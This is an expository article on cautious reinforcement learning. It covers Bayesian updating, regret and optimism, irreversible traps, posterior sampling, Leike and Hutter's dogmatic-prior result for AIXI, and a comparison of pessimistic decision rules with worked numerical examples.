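# Pessimism and Bayesian uncertainty in cautious reinforcement learning, and what caution costs in exploration

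## Why is it hard to learn safely in an unknown environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from a numerical reward which actions work well. The agent usually starts without knowing how its environment behaves and finds out mostly by trying things. Cautious reinforcement learning deals with environments where some of those trials would do irreparable damage. Much of the theory rests on Bayesian uncertainty and pessimism. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about its environment and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. A pessimistic agent judges a plan by a deliberately low estimate of how well it will go. Either kind of caution can keep an agent away from disaster, but it can also keep the agent from ever discovering that a strange-looking option was the best one it had.

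### Histories, world-models and value

At each time step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, by convention a number between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. A world-model $\nu$ is a hypothesis about the environment that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. The true environment $\mu$ is a function of the same kind, but the agent does not know it. In the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) assumes that $\mu$ is among the agent's world-models. This is the realizability assumption, and Leike regards it as weak when the class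 of world-models is large enough, for instance when it contains every computable environment.

Most of the literature works with a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the latest observation, called the state, holds everything relevant about the past, so the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Leike counts most Atari games as MDPs if the last four screen frames together serve as the state. A robot that has to remember which door it locked an hour ago is not in an MDP unless the state includes that memory. The difference matters for safety because algorithms for MDPs typically learn by returning to every state many times, and an agent in the open world may never see the same situation twice.

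To compare policies, the agent needs a single number for each. Adding up all future rewards may give an infinite sum, so the agent multiplies the reward at step $k$ by a discount $\gamma_k$, with discounts that have a finite total. The value of policy $\pi$ in world-model $\nu$, after history $h_{<t}$, is the expected discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

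Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 at every step forever has value 1. The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, 99% of the weight falls on the next 459 steps, so later rewards have little effect on the agent's choices.

### Bayes' rule and kinds of uncertainty

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability $w(\nu)$ for each world-model. After a history it holds the posterior

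$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t}) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h_{<t})}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(h_{<t})},$$

where $\nu(h_{<t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the observations and rewards in the history, taking the agent's actions as given. World-models that predicted the evidence well gain weight from those that predicted it badly.

Suppose a warehouse robot has two world-models of a ramp, one in which the ramp is dry and one in which it is icy, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The robot crosses cleanly with probability 0.9 if the ramp is dry and 0.5 if it is icy. A clean crossing earns a reward of 1, and a slip earns 0. The robot tries the ramp once and slips. A slip has probability 0.1 on a dry ramp and 0.5 on an icy one, so multiplying by the priors gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 0.18, gives a posterior of 0.44 for dry and 0.56 for icy. The expected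 reward of another crossing, averaged over the two world-models, drops from 0.82 to 0.68. The slip makes the dry world-model less probable, but would have refuted it only if that world-model had ruled slips out.

The robot's uncertainty has several sources. One is chance. On an icy ramp each crossing is a coin toss, and no number of crossings will make the next one predictable. Another is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The robot doesn't know whether the ramp is icy, and more crossings would reduce that uncertainty. A third is the choice of prior. Suppose a second engineer thinks 0.3 is a fairer starting probability for dry, and nobody has records of similar ramps to settle it. After the same slip her posterior for dry is 0.08, against 0.44 for her colleague. When there are no agreed probabilities, economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who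 separated it from measurable risk in 1921. With enough crossings the two engineers would come to agree, since both gave the truth some probability at the start, but a bad slip could wreck the robot first.

### Exploration, regret and optimism

The robot learned about the ramp only by driving onto it. The simplest setting for this problem is the multi-armed bandit, an MDP with a single state, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, or arms, each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news website that picks a headline for each visitor and counts clicks. Always showing the headline with the best record so far is exploitation, and a site that does only this may run a mediocre headline forever. Showing another headline to learn how it does is exploration, which loses clicks whenever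 that headline turns out worse.

Regret measures what the agent loses by having to learn. It is the expected reward of the best policy for the true environment, minus the expected reward of the agent's own policy:

$$R_T(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

This sum is undiscounted, so a loss at step one million counts as much as a loss at step one. If regret is sublinear, for instance proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step shrinks to zero, and in that sense the agent has learned the environment. If regret is linear in $T$, the average loss per step levels off at a constant above zero.

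The standard way to get sublinear regret is optimism in the face of uncertainty: act as though each action were as good as the evidence still allows. Lai and Robbins proposed the idea in 1985, according to *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), and Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer turned it into a simple rule, UCB1, in 2002. In the version that *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents, the agent plays each arm once and thereafter picks the arm $a$ with the highest upper confidence bound,

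$$\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{1.5\,\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the arm's average reward before step $t$ and $n_a$ the number of times the agent has played it by then. Say that at step 100 the agent has played arm A 90 times with an average of 0.60, and arm B 9 times with an average of 0.44. The bounds are 0.88 for A and 1.32 for B, so the agent plays B, the arm with the worse record. (Subtracting the margin instead of adding it gives a lower confidence bound, and an agent that ranked the arms by that figure would stay with A.)

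Playing the worse-looking arm makes sense because the agent's uncertainty about that arm limits the loss. Suppose every arm's true average lies between its lower and upper bounds, and the agent picks the arm with the highest upper bound. The best arm's true average is then no higher than the picked arm's upper bound, and the picked arm's true average is at least its own lower bound. So the loss on that step is at most the distance between the picked arm's two bounds, which narrows with every further play. The agent can make a large mistake only when it knows little about an arm, and it then learns a lot from playing it. An arm whose average is $\Delta$ below the best needs about $6\ln T/\Delta^2$ plays before its interval is narrow enough to distinguish it reliably from the best arm. For $\Delta=0.2$ and a horizon of $T=10{,}000$ steps, that is about 1,380 plays and 276 in lost reward. With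 a horizon of a million steps, the loss rises only to about 415. Over all possible gaps, the worst-case regret for $A$ arms grows roughly as $\sqrt{AT}$, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

The idea carries over to MDPs. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced UCRL2, which keeps a set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given the data. It picks the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward and follows a near-optimal policy for it. Whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair doubles, the algorithm recomputes the set and chooses again. With high probability, its regret is at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. The diameter $D$ is the average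 number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest.

### What optimism takes for granted

The diameter is in the bound because a bad exploratory step can land the agent in a poor region, from which it may need up to $D$ steps to return. If there is no way back, $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Jaksch and colleagues thought a finite diameter was necessary for any interesting regret bound, and they proved that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in every MDP. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still assumes a finite diameter, which is what "communicating" means.

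Strictly, an MDP is ergodic if every policy eventually reaches every state, and communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses "ergodic" for the second, weaker property. The weaker property is the one that matters for safety, because no error is permanent if some route back always exists.

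Many proofs get the same protection by dividing time into episodes and resetting the environment after each one, so a mistake can ruin only one episode. In bandits, the protection comes from bounded rewards, since one pull of an arm with rewards between 0 and 1 can lose at most 1. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) remove that bound. Their agent sees an input and may either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, for a reward that can fall without limit as the input gets less familiar. They show that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from the familiar is infinite, there is a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits on the first round has infinite expected regret. UCB1 commits early in this way, since it starts by trying each action once.

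For history-based environments, Leike states the condition as recoverability. One agent follows the worst possible policy up to step $t$ and then switches to the optimal one, while another behaves optimally throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference in the value still available to them goes to zero as $t$ grows. Under geometric discounting the agent's horizon never lengthens, so the environment must allow faster and faster recovery, and even an MDP with a finite diameter can fail to be recoverable.

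### Traps

A trap is a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which reward stays low. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a state in which the agent's regret grows at least in proportion to time. Her example has only two states and two actions. The agent starts in $s_1$ and considers two world-models that differ only in which action leads to the trap.

| State | Action | In world-model 1 | In world-model 2 |
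|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $a$ | stay in $s_1$, reward 1 | go to $s_2$, reward 0 |
| $s_1$ | $b$ | go to $s_2$, reward 0 | stay in $s_1$, reward 1 |
| $s_2$ | $a$ or $b$ | stay in $s_2$, reward 0 | stay in $s_2$, reward 0 |

If the agent's first action is wrong, it earns nothing from then on, while the best policy earns 1 per step, so its regret after $T$ steps is $T$. Randomizing does not help. If the agent starts with $a$ with probability $p$, its expected regret is at least $(1-p)T$ in world-model 1 and at least $pT$ in world-model 2, and the larger of these is always at least $T/2$. Better inference does not help either, because the only observation that could distinguish the world-models comes after the first action. Over a million steps, a wrong first action leads to a regret of a million, compared with about 415 from the inferior arm in the bandit example. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and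 colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and no algorithm that learns only from its own trials can solve it.

Optimism makes the problem worse. In a modified version of the example, the agent knows that $a$ is safe and gives a reward of 0.6 per step, while $b$ leads irrevocably to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step forever. After a thousand safe steps, the agent still has no data on $b$. An optimistic agent then tries $b$ because its highest plausible value is 1. Kosoy observes that algorithms with sublinear episodic regret over sufficiently general classes of environments end up entering every trap they encounter. Cohen and colleagues proved a related theorem about thorough explorers in general.

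Some theory avoids the problem of traps by changing how it measures success. Asymptotic optimality requires the agent's value to converge to the best value achievable from its current position. An agent in $s_2$ counts as optimal because it gets 0, which is the best value achievable there. Cohen and colleagues point this out themselves, and Plaut and colleagues group such criteria with the assumption that all errors are recoverable. The criterion is a reasonable measure of whether an agent has stopped making avoidable mistakes, but it doesn't count the mistake that put the agent in $s_2$.

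A more practical reply is to let the agent make its fatal errors in a simulator, which can be reset. This works well for board games and video games. It works less well for surgery or spacecraft, Kosoy's examples, where a simulation may leave out a detail that proves fatal. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations after deployment that its laboratory training did not prepare it for. Methods based on simplified assumptions often still work when those assumptions fail. For example, an algorithm designed for bell-shaped noise usually does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the same is true of the assumption that no damage is permanent, since an algorithm designed under it contains nothing that would make it avoid causing such damage.

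The agent therefore has to learn about $b$ from prior knowledge, a person who can step in, or a default action known to be safe, rather than from its own trials. That leaves two questions. How can an agent avoid the fatal action before it has seen what the action does? And if it avoids every action it doesn't know to be safe, what does it fail to learn in the world where $b$ is the right choice?

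## Does a Bayesian posterior by itself make an agent cautious?

An agent that gives some probability to the possibility that action $b$ leads to a trap has a reason to avoid $b$, because that possibility lowers the reward it expects. A Bayes-optimal agent, which follows the policy with the highest value averaged over its beliefs, weighs that danger against everything else it believes about $b$, including what it could learn by trying it. The resulting behavior sometimes looks cautious, and how often it does depends on the size of the possible gain and on the prior.

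### Planning with beliefs

Averaging would be simple if the agent's beliefs stayed as they are. But each action brings evidence, the evidence changes the posterior, and the agent's later choices depend on the new posterior. The standard solution is to make the belief part of the state. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, studied the resulting problem as a "Bayes-adaptive" Markov decision process. If the agent is in state $x$ and holds posterior $w$, the highest value it can expect is

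$$V(x,w)=\max_a\sum_{x',\,r}P_w(x',r\mid x,a)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V(x',w')\big],$$

where $P_w$ is the probability of the next state and reward, averaged over the world-models, and $w'$ is the posterior after the agent has seen them. The agent knows $P_w$, so this is an ordinary planning problem, though one with vastly more states, and Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, call it intractable in general. The equation contains no bonus for curiosity. Information counts only if it changes $w'$ in a way that leads to better choices later.

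In a two-round bandit, for example, a safe arm always gives a reward of $s$, while an unknown arm gives 1 with fixed probability $\theta$ and otherwise 0. The agent's prior for $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to success on the first try of the unknown arm. This probability rises to 2/3 after a success and falls to 1/3 after a failure.

Suppose $s$ lies between 1/3 and 2/3. An agent that tries the unknown arm first should then stay with it after a success and switch to the safe arm after a failure. That plan is worth

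$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot s=\tfrac56+\tfrac s2,$$

whereas playing safe twice is worth $2s$. So the agent explores only if $s$ is below 5/9. (Playing safe first and trying the unknown arm second is never the best plan, since the agent would have no round left in which to use the result.)

An agent that considered only the next reward would explore only for $s$ below 1/2, so the difference between 1/2 and 5/9 comes from the value of information. With $s=0.52$, trying the unknown arm lowers the expected reward by 0.02 in the first round but raises it by 0.073 in the second, because half the time the first result raises the arm's expected reward to 2/3. With $s=0.6$, the agent plays safe in both rounds, even though it believes there is a 40% chance that the unknown arm is better. That is the right decision given its beliefs, because one remaining round is too little to make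 up for the expected loss from trying the arm.

### How a Bayes-optimal agent stops learning for good

It would be natural to expect that an agent with unlimited time eventually tries everything worth trying. With discounting it does not. Take the same two arms, an endless sequence of rounds and $\gamma=0.99$. Make exploration as attractive as possible by assuming that a single try reveals $\theta$ exactly. The larger of $\theta$ and $s$ is on average $(1+s^2)/2$, so trying the unknown arm is worth

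$$0.01\cdot\tfrac12+0.99\cdot\tfrac{1+s^2}{2}.$$

For any $s$ from 0.91 up to about 1, this is less than $s$, so the agent plays the safe arm. It learns nothing about the unknown arm and faces the same decision with the same beliefs in the next round, so it never tries that arm. At $s=0.91$, it assigns a 9% probability to the unknown arm being better.

For lower $s$ the agent does explore, but an unlucky result can make it stop too early. When $s=0.78$, playing the unknown arm until its first failure and then returning to the safe arm is worth 0.7806, slightly more than the safe arm's 0.78, so a Bayes-optimal agent starts with the unknown arm. If the first try fails, a second is worth at most 0.779, even if it revealed $\theta$ exactly, so the agent returns to the safe arm and stays there. If $\theta$ is 0.9, this happens one time in ten, and the agent then loses 0.12 on every later step.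 Its regret is therefore linear, even though its policy was optimal under its prior.

Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product and can choose from a finite set of prices. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts his result that a seller who follows the optimal policy may never find out what the demand is.

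Harrison and colleagues give an example in which the seller stops learning even though every customer provides a new observation. The seller has two models of demand. At price $p$, a customer buys with probability $1.4-0.9p$ in one model and $0.8-0.3p$ in the other. At a price of 1, both models give a probability of 0.5, so neither a sale nor a refusal helps the seller tell which is true. The seller always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. If its belief in the second model reaches 2/3, that price is exactly 1, and no further observation will change its belief. The best price is 0.78 in the first model and 1.33 in the second, so from then on the seller loses about 8% of its potential expected revenue per customer if the first model is true, or 6% if the second is. Harrison and colleagues prove that prices can converge to the uninformative one under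 this short-sighted rule. They add that McLennan had shown in 1984 that the same can happen under the optimal policy, which takes future learning into account.

These results require discounting, which limits how much any discovery can be worth. Whether they count as failures depends on the measure of performance. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, deliberately use discounted reward, where most of the bandit literature uses regret, and under discounted reward a small loss in the distant future hardly matters. The results also depend on the structure of the problem. In *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis let every arm's expected reward depend linearly on one unknown number. Each pull then gives information about all the arms, and the optimal discounted policy does settle on the best one.

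### Averaging is not risk aversion

The agent in these examples gives up on an arm because the arm looks mediocre. Bayes-optimal planning treats a trap differently. In the modified example of the previous section, action $a$ gives 0.6 per step, while $b$ leads irrevocably to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step. If $p$ is the probability that this reward is 1, the expected reward from $b$ is $p$ per step, so the agent chooses $b$ only if $p$ is above 0.6.

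If the agent can instead return to $a$ after a single step of $b$, with everything else unchanged, then at $\gamma=0.99$ trying $b$ has the higher expected return once $p$ exceeds 1.5%, rather than 60%. The difference is due entirely to irreversibility. An agent that can go back loses only one step if $b$ turns out badly, and then knows to avoid it. Without that option, the agent learns the result too late to act on it, so the information has no value in the Bayes-adaptive equation.

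Still, a threshold of 60% means that the agent will accept a risk of permanent ruin of almost 40%. A risk-averse agent would prefer a certain 0.6 to a gamble that pays 0.6 on average. A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between them because it values a gamble only by its average payoff. If a disaster has probability $q$ and would lose the agent $L$, the agent accepts the risk whenever its gain in the other cases is larger than $qL/(1-q)$. For example, it will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 500 if it gains 0.51 the rest of the time. Nor does it give epistemic uncertainty extra weight. In a final, irreversible choice, a 0.1% chance of disaster has the same effect whether the estimate comes from thorough testing or from a guess in the prior.

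### Posterior sampling

Many algorithms save computation by drawing one world-model at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true. This method, called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed it for MDPs with episodes of a fixed length $\tau$. At the start of each episode, the agent draws an MDP from its posterior, computes an optimal policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior.

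Osband and colleagues point out that posterior sampling is neither Bayes-optimal nor an approximation of Bayes-optimal behaviour. In the two-round bandit with $s=0.6$, it tries the unknown arm in the first round with probability 0.4, the chance that a uniform draw exceeds 0.6. It would do the same if there were only one round, when nothing it learned could help. A Bayes-optimal agent would never try the arm in either case.

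In return for this wastefulness, posterior sampling comes with a guarantee. After $T$ steps in an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, its expected regret is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]=O\!\left(\tau S\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}\right).$$

This is Bayesian regret, meaning that the expectation also runs over the true MDP, treated as a draw from the agent's prior. The proof uses the fact that, given the history, the true MDP and the sampled one have the same probability distribution. Their best achievable values are therefore equal on average, although the agent can compute only the sampled MDP's. Expected regret is then the average difference between what the chosen policy would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the true one. That difference depends on the states and actions the policy visits, and each visit provides data that reduce it.

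The argument for posterior sampling is close to the one for optimism. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proves that any sequence of confidence bounds of the kind an optimistic algorithm would need to construct also yields a bound on the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling, even though the posterior sampling agent never has to compute those confidence bounds.

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, have since tightened the result. They prove a Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for $K$ episodes of length $H$, up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with $K$. The 2013 bound in the same notation is $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$, or ten for an MDP with 100 states. No algorithm can improve on the new rate if the environment's rules may differ from one step of the episode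 to the next. Both bounds hold for any prior, including priors under which evidence about one state changes beliefs about another.

The bound holds for any prior, but it is an average over environments, weighted by their prior probability. For an environment with prior probability $w$, it allows regret $1/w$ times as large, so the guarantee is a thousand times weaker for an environment that the designer gave a one-in-a-thousand chance. The agent must also be able to sample from the exact posterior and solve the sampled MDP. Most important for safety, the bound relies on the reset after every episode. An agent that is never reset has a single episode of length $T$, for which the bound is larger than $T$ and therefore guarantees nothing.

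Posterior sampling is dangerous when there are traps. Suppose the agent assigns 5% probability to the good version of the irreversible action $b$. A Bayes-optimal agent with that posterior never chooses $b$. A posterior-sampling agent chooses $b$ whenever it draws the good version, and the safe actions it takes until then don't change the 5%. After 100 draws, the chance that it has chosen $b$ is 99.4%.

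The same persistence makes posterior sampling good at learning. Cohen and colleagues explain that the true world-model never loses all its posterior probability, so the agent samples it infinitely often and becomes thoroughly familiar with its optimal policy. If a false world-model predicts more reward, the agent eventually samples that one too and finds that the prediction was wrong. If the agent waits longer and longer between draws, its average shortfall from the best value still available to it goes to zero, even in environments that are not MDPs.

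The regret bound is also consistent with incomplete learning. The policy that maximizes undiscounted expected reward over $T$ steps has, by definition, the lowest possible Bayesian regret, so any regret bound for posterior sampling also applies to that policy. An agent that averages over its beliefs can therefore learn as thoroughly as one that samples from them, if it values the distant future enough.

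### The dogmatic prior

In the irreversible version of the example, the agent's posterior for $b$ equals its prior until it chooses $b$. If one engineer gives the good version a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.7, the first engineer's robot will never choose $b$ and the second's will choose it on the first step. The example is too small to show whether an agent with a rich enough set of world-models would depend less on its prior.

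The natural test case is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal, and its world-models include every computable environment. Environments that a shorter program can generate get more prior probability. No real computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of what unlimited computation could achieve. Its definition leaves one choice open, the universal Turing machine, which amounts to the programming language in which one measures the length of a program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unfortunate choice can make AIXI follow almost any policy whatever. The proof constructs what they call a dogmatic prior:

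1. Start with any prior that gives positive probability to every computable environment, and let $\xi$ be the average of those environments under that prior. Choose any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. At the first departure from $\pi$, the agent goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever.
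3. Form a new prior by giving weight $\tfrac12$ to $\nu$ and $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$ to $\xi$. Every computable environment still has positive probability, so this prior is as legitimate, formally, as the original.
4. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict every observation with the same probability. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative weights alone, and the posterior probability of $\nu$ remains $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ however long the agent lives.
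5. A departure from $\pi$ earns 0 if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 if $\xi$ is, so its value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ has the same value as under $\xi$. Whenever that value is above $\varepsilon$, the only optimal action is the one that $\pi$ prescribes.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from $\pi$ leads to hell, and an expected reward of 0.02 per step is enough to keep it following $\pi$. Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI will also get only every third bit right, although it would average 1/2 per bit by tossing a coin.

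In his thesis, Leike adapts the proof to classes that lack the unusual feature that $\xi$, an average of environments, is itself one of the environments. Each world-model gets a twin that is identical as long as the agent follows $\pi$ but sends the agent to hell if it deviates, and the prior strongly favours the twins. For the warehouse robot, each model of the ramp would be paired with one in which leaving the painted route destroys the robot. Trips along the painted route would never be evidence for the original model over its twin.

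Bayesian prediction doesn't have this weakness, because a forecaster with a bad prior sees tomorrow's weather whatever it predicted and can learn from its errors. Leike and Hutter calculate that a program for the original Turing machine needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Those bits make little difference to the bound on a forecaster's total errors, but the same change of machine can lock an agent into the same behaviour for life. AIXI does learn to predict the consequences of the policy it follows, but it may never learn what would have happened under a different one.

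So a Bayes-optimal agent can give positive probability to the truth, update correctly and still behave very badly forever. The theorem also shows that a cautious agent can be unsafe. A dogmatic agent is extremely cautious, but if $\pi$ does damage that the reward doesn't reflect, the agent will keep doing it because it expects stopping to be worse.

The theorem does not show that a prior somebody would choose in good faith has this effect. Leike and Hutter regard the Turing machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require a machine that translates easily to and from some reference machine, but the result would then depend on the choice of reference. The theorem also applies only to agents that look ahead, because a hell deters no others. An AIXI that cares only about the next reward predicts sequences well under any of these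 priors. If the world-models are all ergodic MDPs, they contain no hell, and a Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon keeps growing converges to optimal behaviour. An agent can also stop following $\pi$ once it expects almost no reward from it. Forcing AIXI to explore more would remove the dependence on the prior, but Leike and Hutter warn that the best-known agent of this kind must take actions that it knows are very likely to be costly or dangerous.

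A prior can equally well make the agent reckless, by placing a heaven where the dogmatic prior has a hell. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them, and they deliberately use this dependence. True rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models also allow a large negative reward, $-L$. In the example with $a$ and $b$, suppose that the bad version of $b$ pays $-99$ per step instead of 0. The agent still averages, but the largest risk it will accept to get the good version falls from 40% to 0.4%. The low reward never actually has to occur, but it must keep some posterior probability in situations that the agent hasn't seen before. Ebtekar and Cohen rely on a prior over all computable environments to ensure this.

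## How does pessimism turn uncertainty into caution?

Ebtekar and Cohen make a Bayes-optimal agent cautious by changing the rewards it considers possible. Other designs leave the rewards alone and replace each plan's average value with a lower estimate, called its pessimistic value. These designs respond to different features of the agent's uncertainty and can reach opposite decisions from the same posterior.

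### Five rules and one decision

Suppose the warehouse robot has a familiar route worth 0.6. It assigns a posterior probability of 0.95 to world-model A, in which a novel route is worth 0.9, and 0.05 to world-model B, in which the novel route is worth 0. The robot makes this choice once and cannot change it. The novel route's expected value is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so a Bayes-optimal robot takes it.

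Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use the worst case over the most probable world-models. Their agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability and adds them to a set, starting from the top, until their total probability exceeds the pessimism level β. Writing $\mathcal M^\beta_t$ for that set, the agent plans with the policy

$$\pi^\beta_t=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta_t}V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

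With β = 0.90, world-model A alone is enough to fill the set, so the novel route has a pessimistic value of 0.9 and the robot takes it. With β = 0.97, the set must also include B, which lowers the route's pessimistic value to 0, so the robot stays on the familiar route.

Algorithms that use a lower confidence bound usually compute the penalty from how often an action occurs in the data. A Bayesian robot can instead use the standard deviation of the route's value across its posterior, which is 0.196 here. Subtracting one standard deviation from 0.855 gives 0.66, and subtracting two gives 0.46.

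A posterior quantile is a value that a plan has at most a chosen probability of falling below. The 10% quantile is the lowest number $v$ such that the plan's value is at most $v$ with posterior probability of at least 10%. World-model B has a posterior probability of only 5%, so the 10% quantile of the novel route is 0.9.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance, is the mean of the worst tail beyond such a cut-off. The worst 10% of the robot's posterior is made up of B's 5% and another 5% from A, so the mean is half of 0.9, or 0.45.

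Finally, the robot can average as usual but assign B an outcome of $-L$ instead of 0, as in Ebtekar and Cohen's design. The novel route is then worth $0.855-0.05L$, which is less than 0.6 once $L$ exceeds 5.1. (Only the position of the rewards within the range matters. Ebtekar and Cohen note that one could equally keep the possible rewards between 0 and 1 and squeeze the real ones into the top of that range. For $L=5.1$ this would be the top 16%.)

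| Rule | Setting | Value of novel route | Choice | Refuses the novel route if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 0.855 | novel | never |
| Worst case over the top world-models | β = 0.90 | 0.9 | novel | β is 0.95 or more |
| | β = 0.97 | 0 | familiar | |
| Lower confidence bound | 1 standard deviation | 0.66 | novel | the penalty is above 1.3 standard deviations |
| | 2 standard deviations | 0.46 | familiar | |
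| Quantile | 10% | 0.9 | novel | the level is 5% or less |
| Mean of the worst tail | 10% | 0.45 | familiar | the tail is smaller than 15% |
| Average with $-L$ | $L=5$ | 0.605 | novel | $L$ is above 5.1 |
| | $L=10$ | 0.355 | familiar | |

Under every pessimistic rule in the table, the agent refuses the novel route with some settings and takes it with others. Changing the example reveals more lasting differences between the rules.

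Suppose that B stands for wrecking the warehouse, with a value of −100. The average falls to −4.1 and the mean of the worst 10% to −49.6. The 10% quantile and the worst case at β = 0.90 are still 0.9, because neither depends on what lies beyond its cut-off, however bad it is. Within the cut-off, the worst-case rule ignores probability, so at β = 0.97 B alone determines the result, even though A is 19 times as probable.

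The worst-case rule also depends on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. If the designer splits A into a hundred variants that differ only in the color of the warehouse walls, each with a probability of 0.0095, world-model B becomes the most probable and enters the set first. The robot then refuses the novel route at any β, although the danger hasn't changed. The split doesn't affect the other rules. In general, a set that holds more than β of the posterior leaves out less than 1 − β, so its worst case is never higher than the (1 − β) quantile, but it can be much lower.

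Most of these rules treat epistemic uncertainty differently from chance. Suppose the robot is certain of a single world-model, in which the novel route fails 5% of the time and is otherwise worth 0.9. The route's value in that world-model is 0.855, and a worst-case robot accepts it at any β, because it takes the worst over world-models but averages within each. The same is true of the quantile, the tail mean and the lower confidence bound, as long as the robot applies them to the spread of values across its posterior. Averaging with $-L$ treats epistemic uncertainty and chance alike, as all averaging does. A robot could also assume the worst about chance itself, as in a learning rule Heger proposed in 1994, but Cohen and Hutter report that Gaskett's 2003 experiments found such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

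### Is it rational to assume the worst?

Under a standard theory of rational choice, an agent should assign one probability to each event and maximize its expected utility. The best-known challenge to this theory is a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of black and red. Each bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn is the chosen color. People are typically indifferent between the colors in either urn, but for either color they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain these preferences. Preferring urn A for a bet on black implies that black has a probability below 1/2 in urn B, and preferring urn A for a bet on red implies the same for red, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

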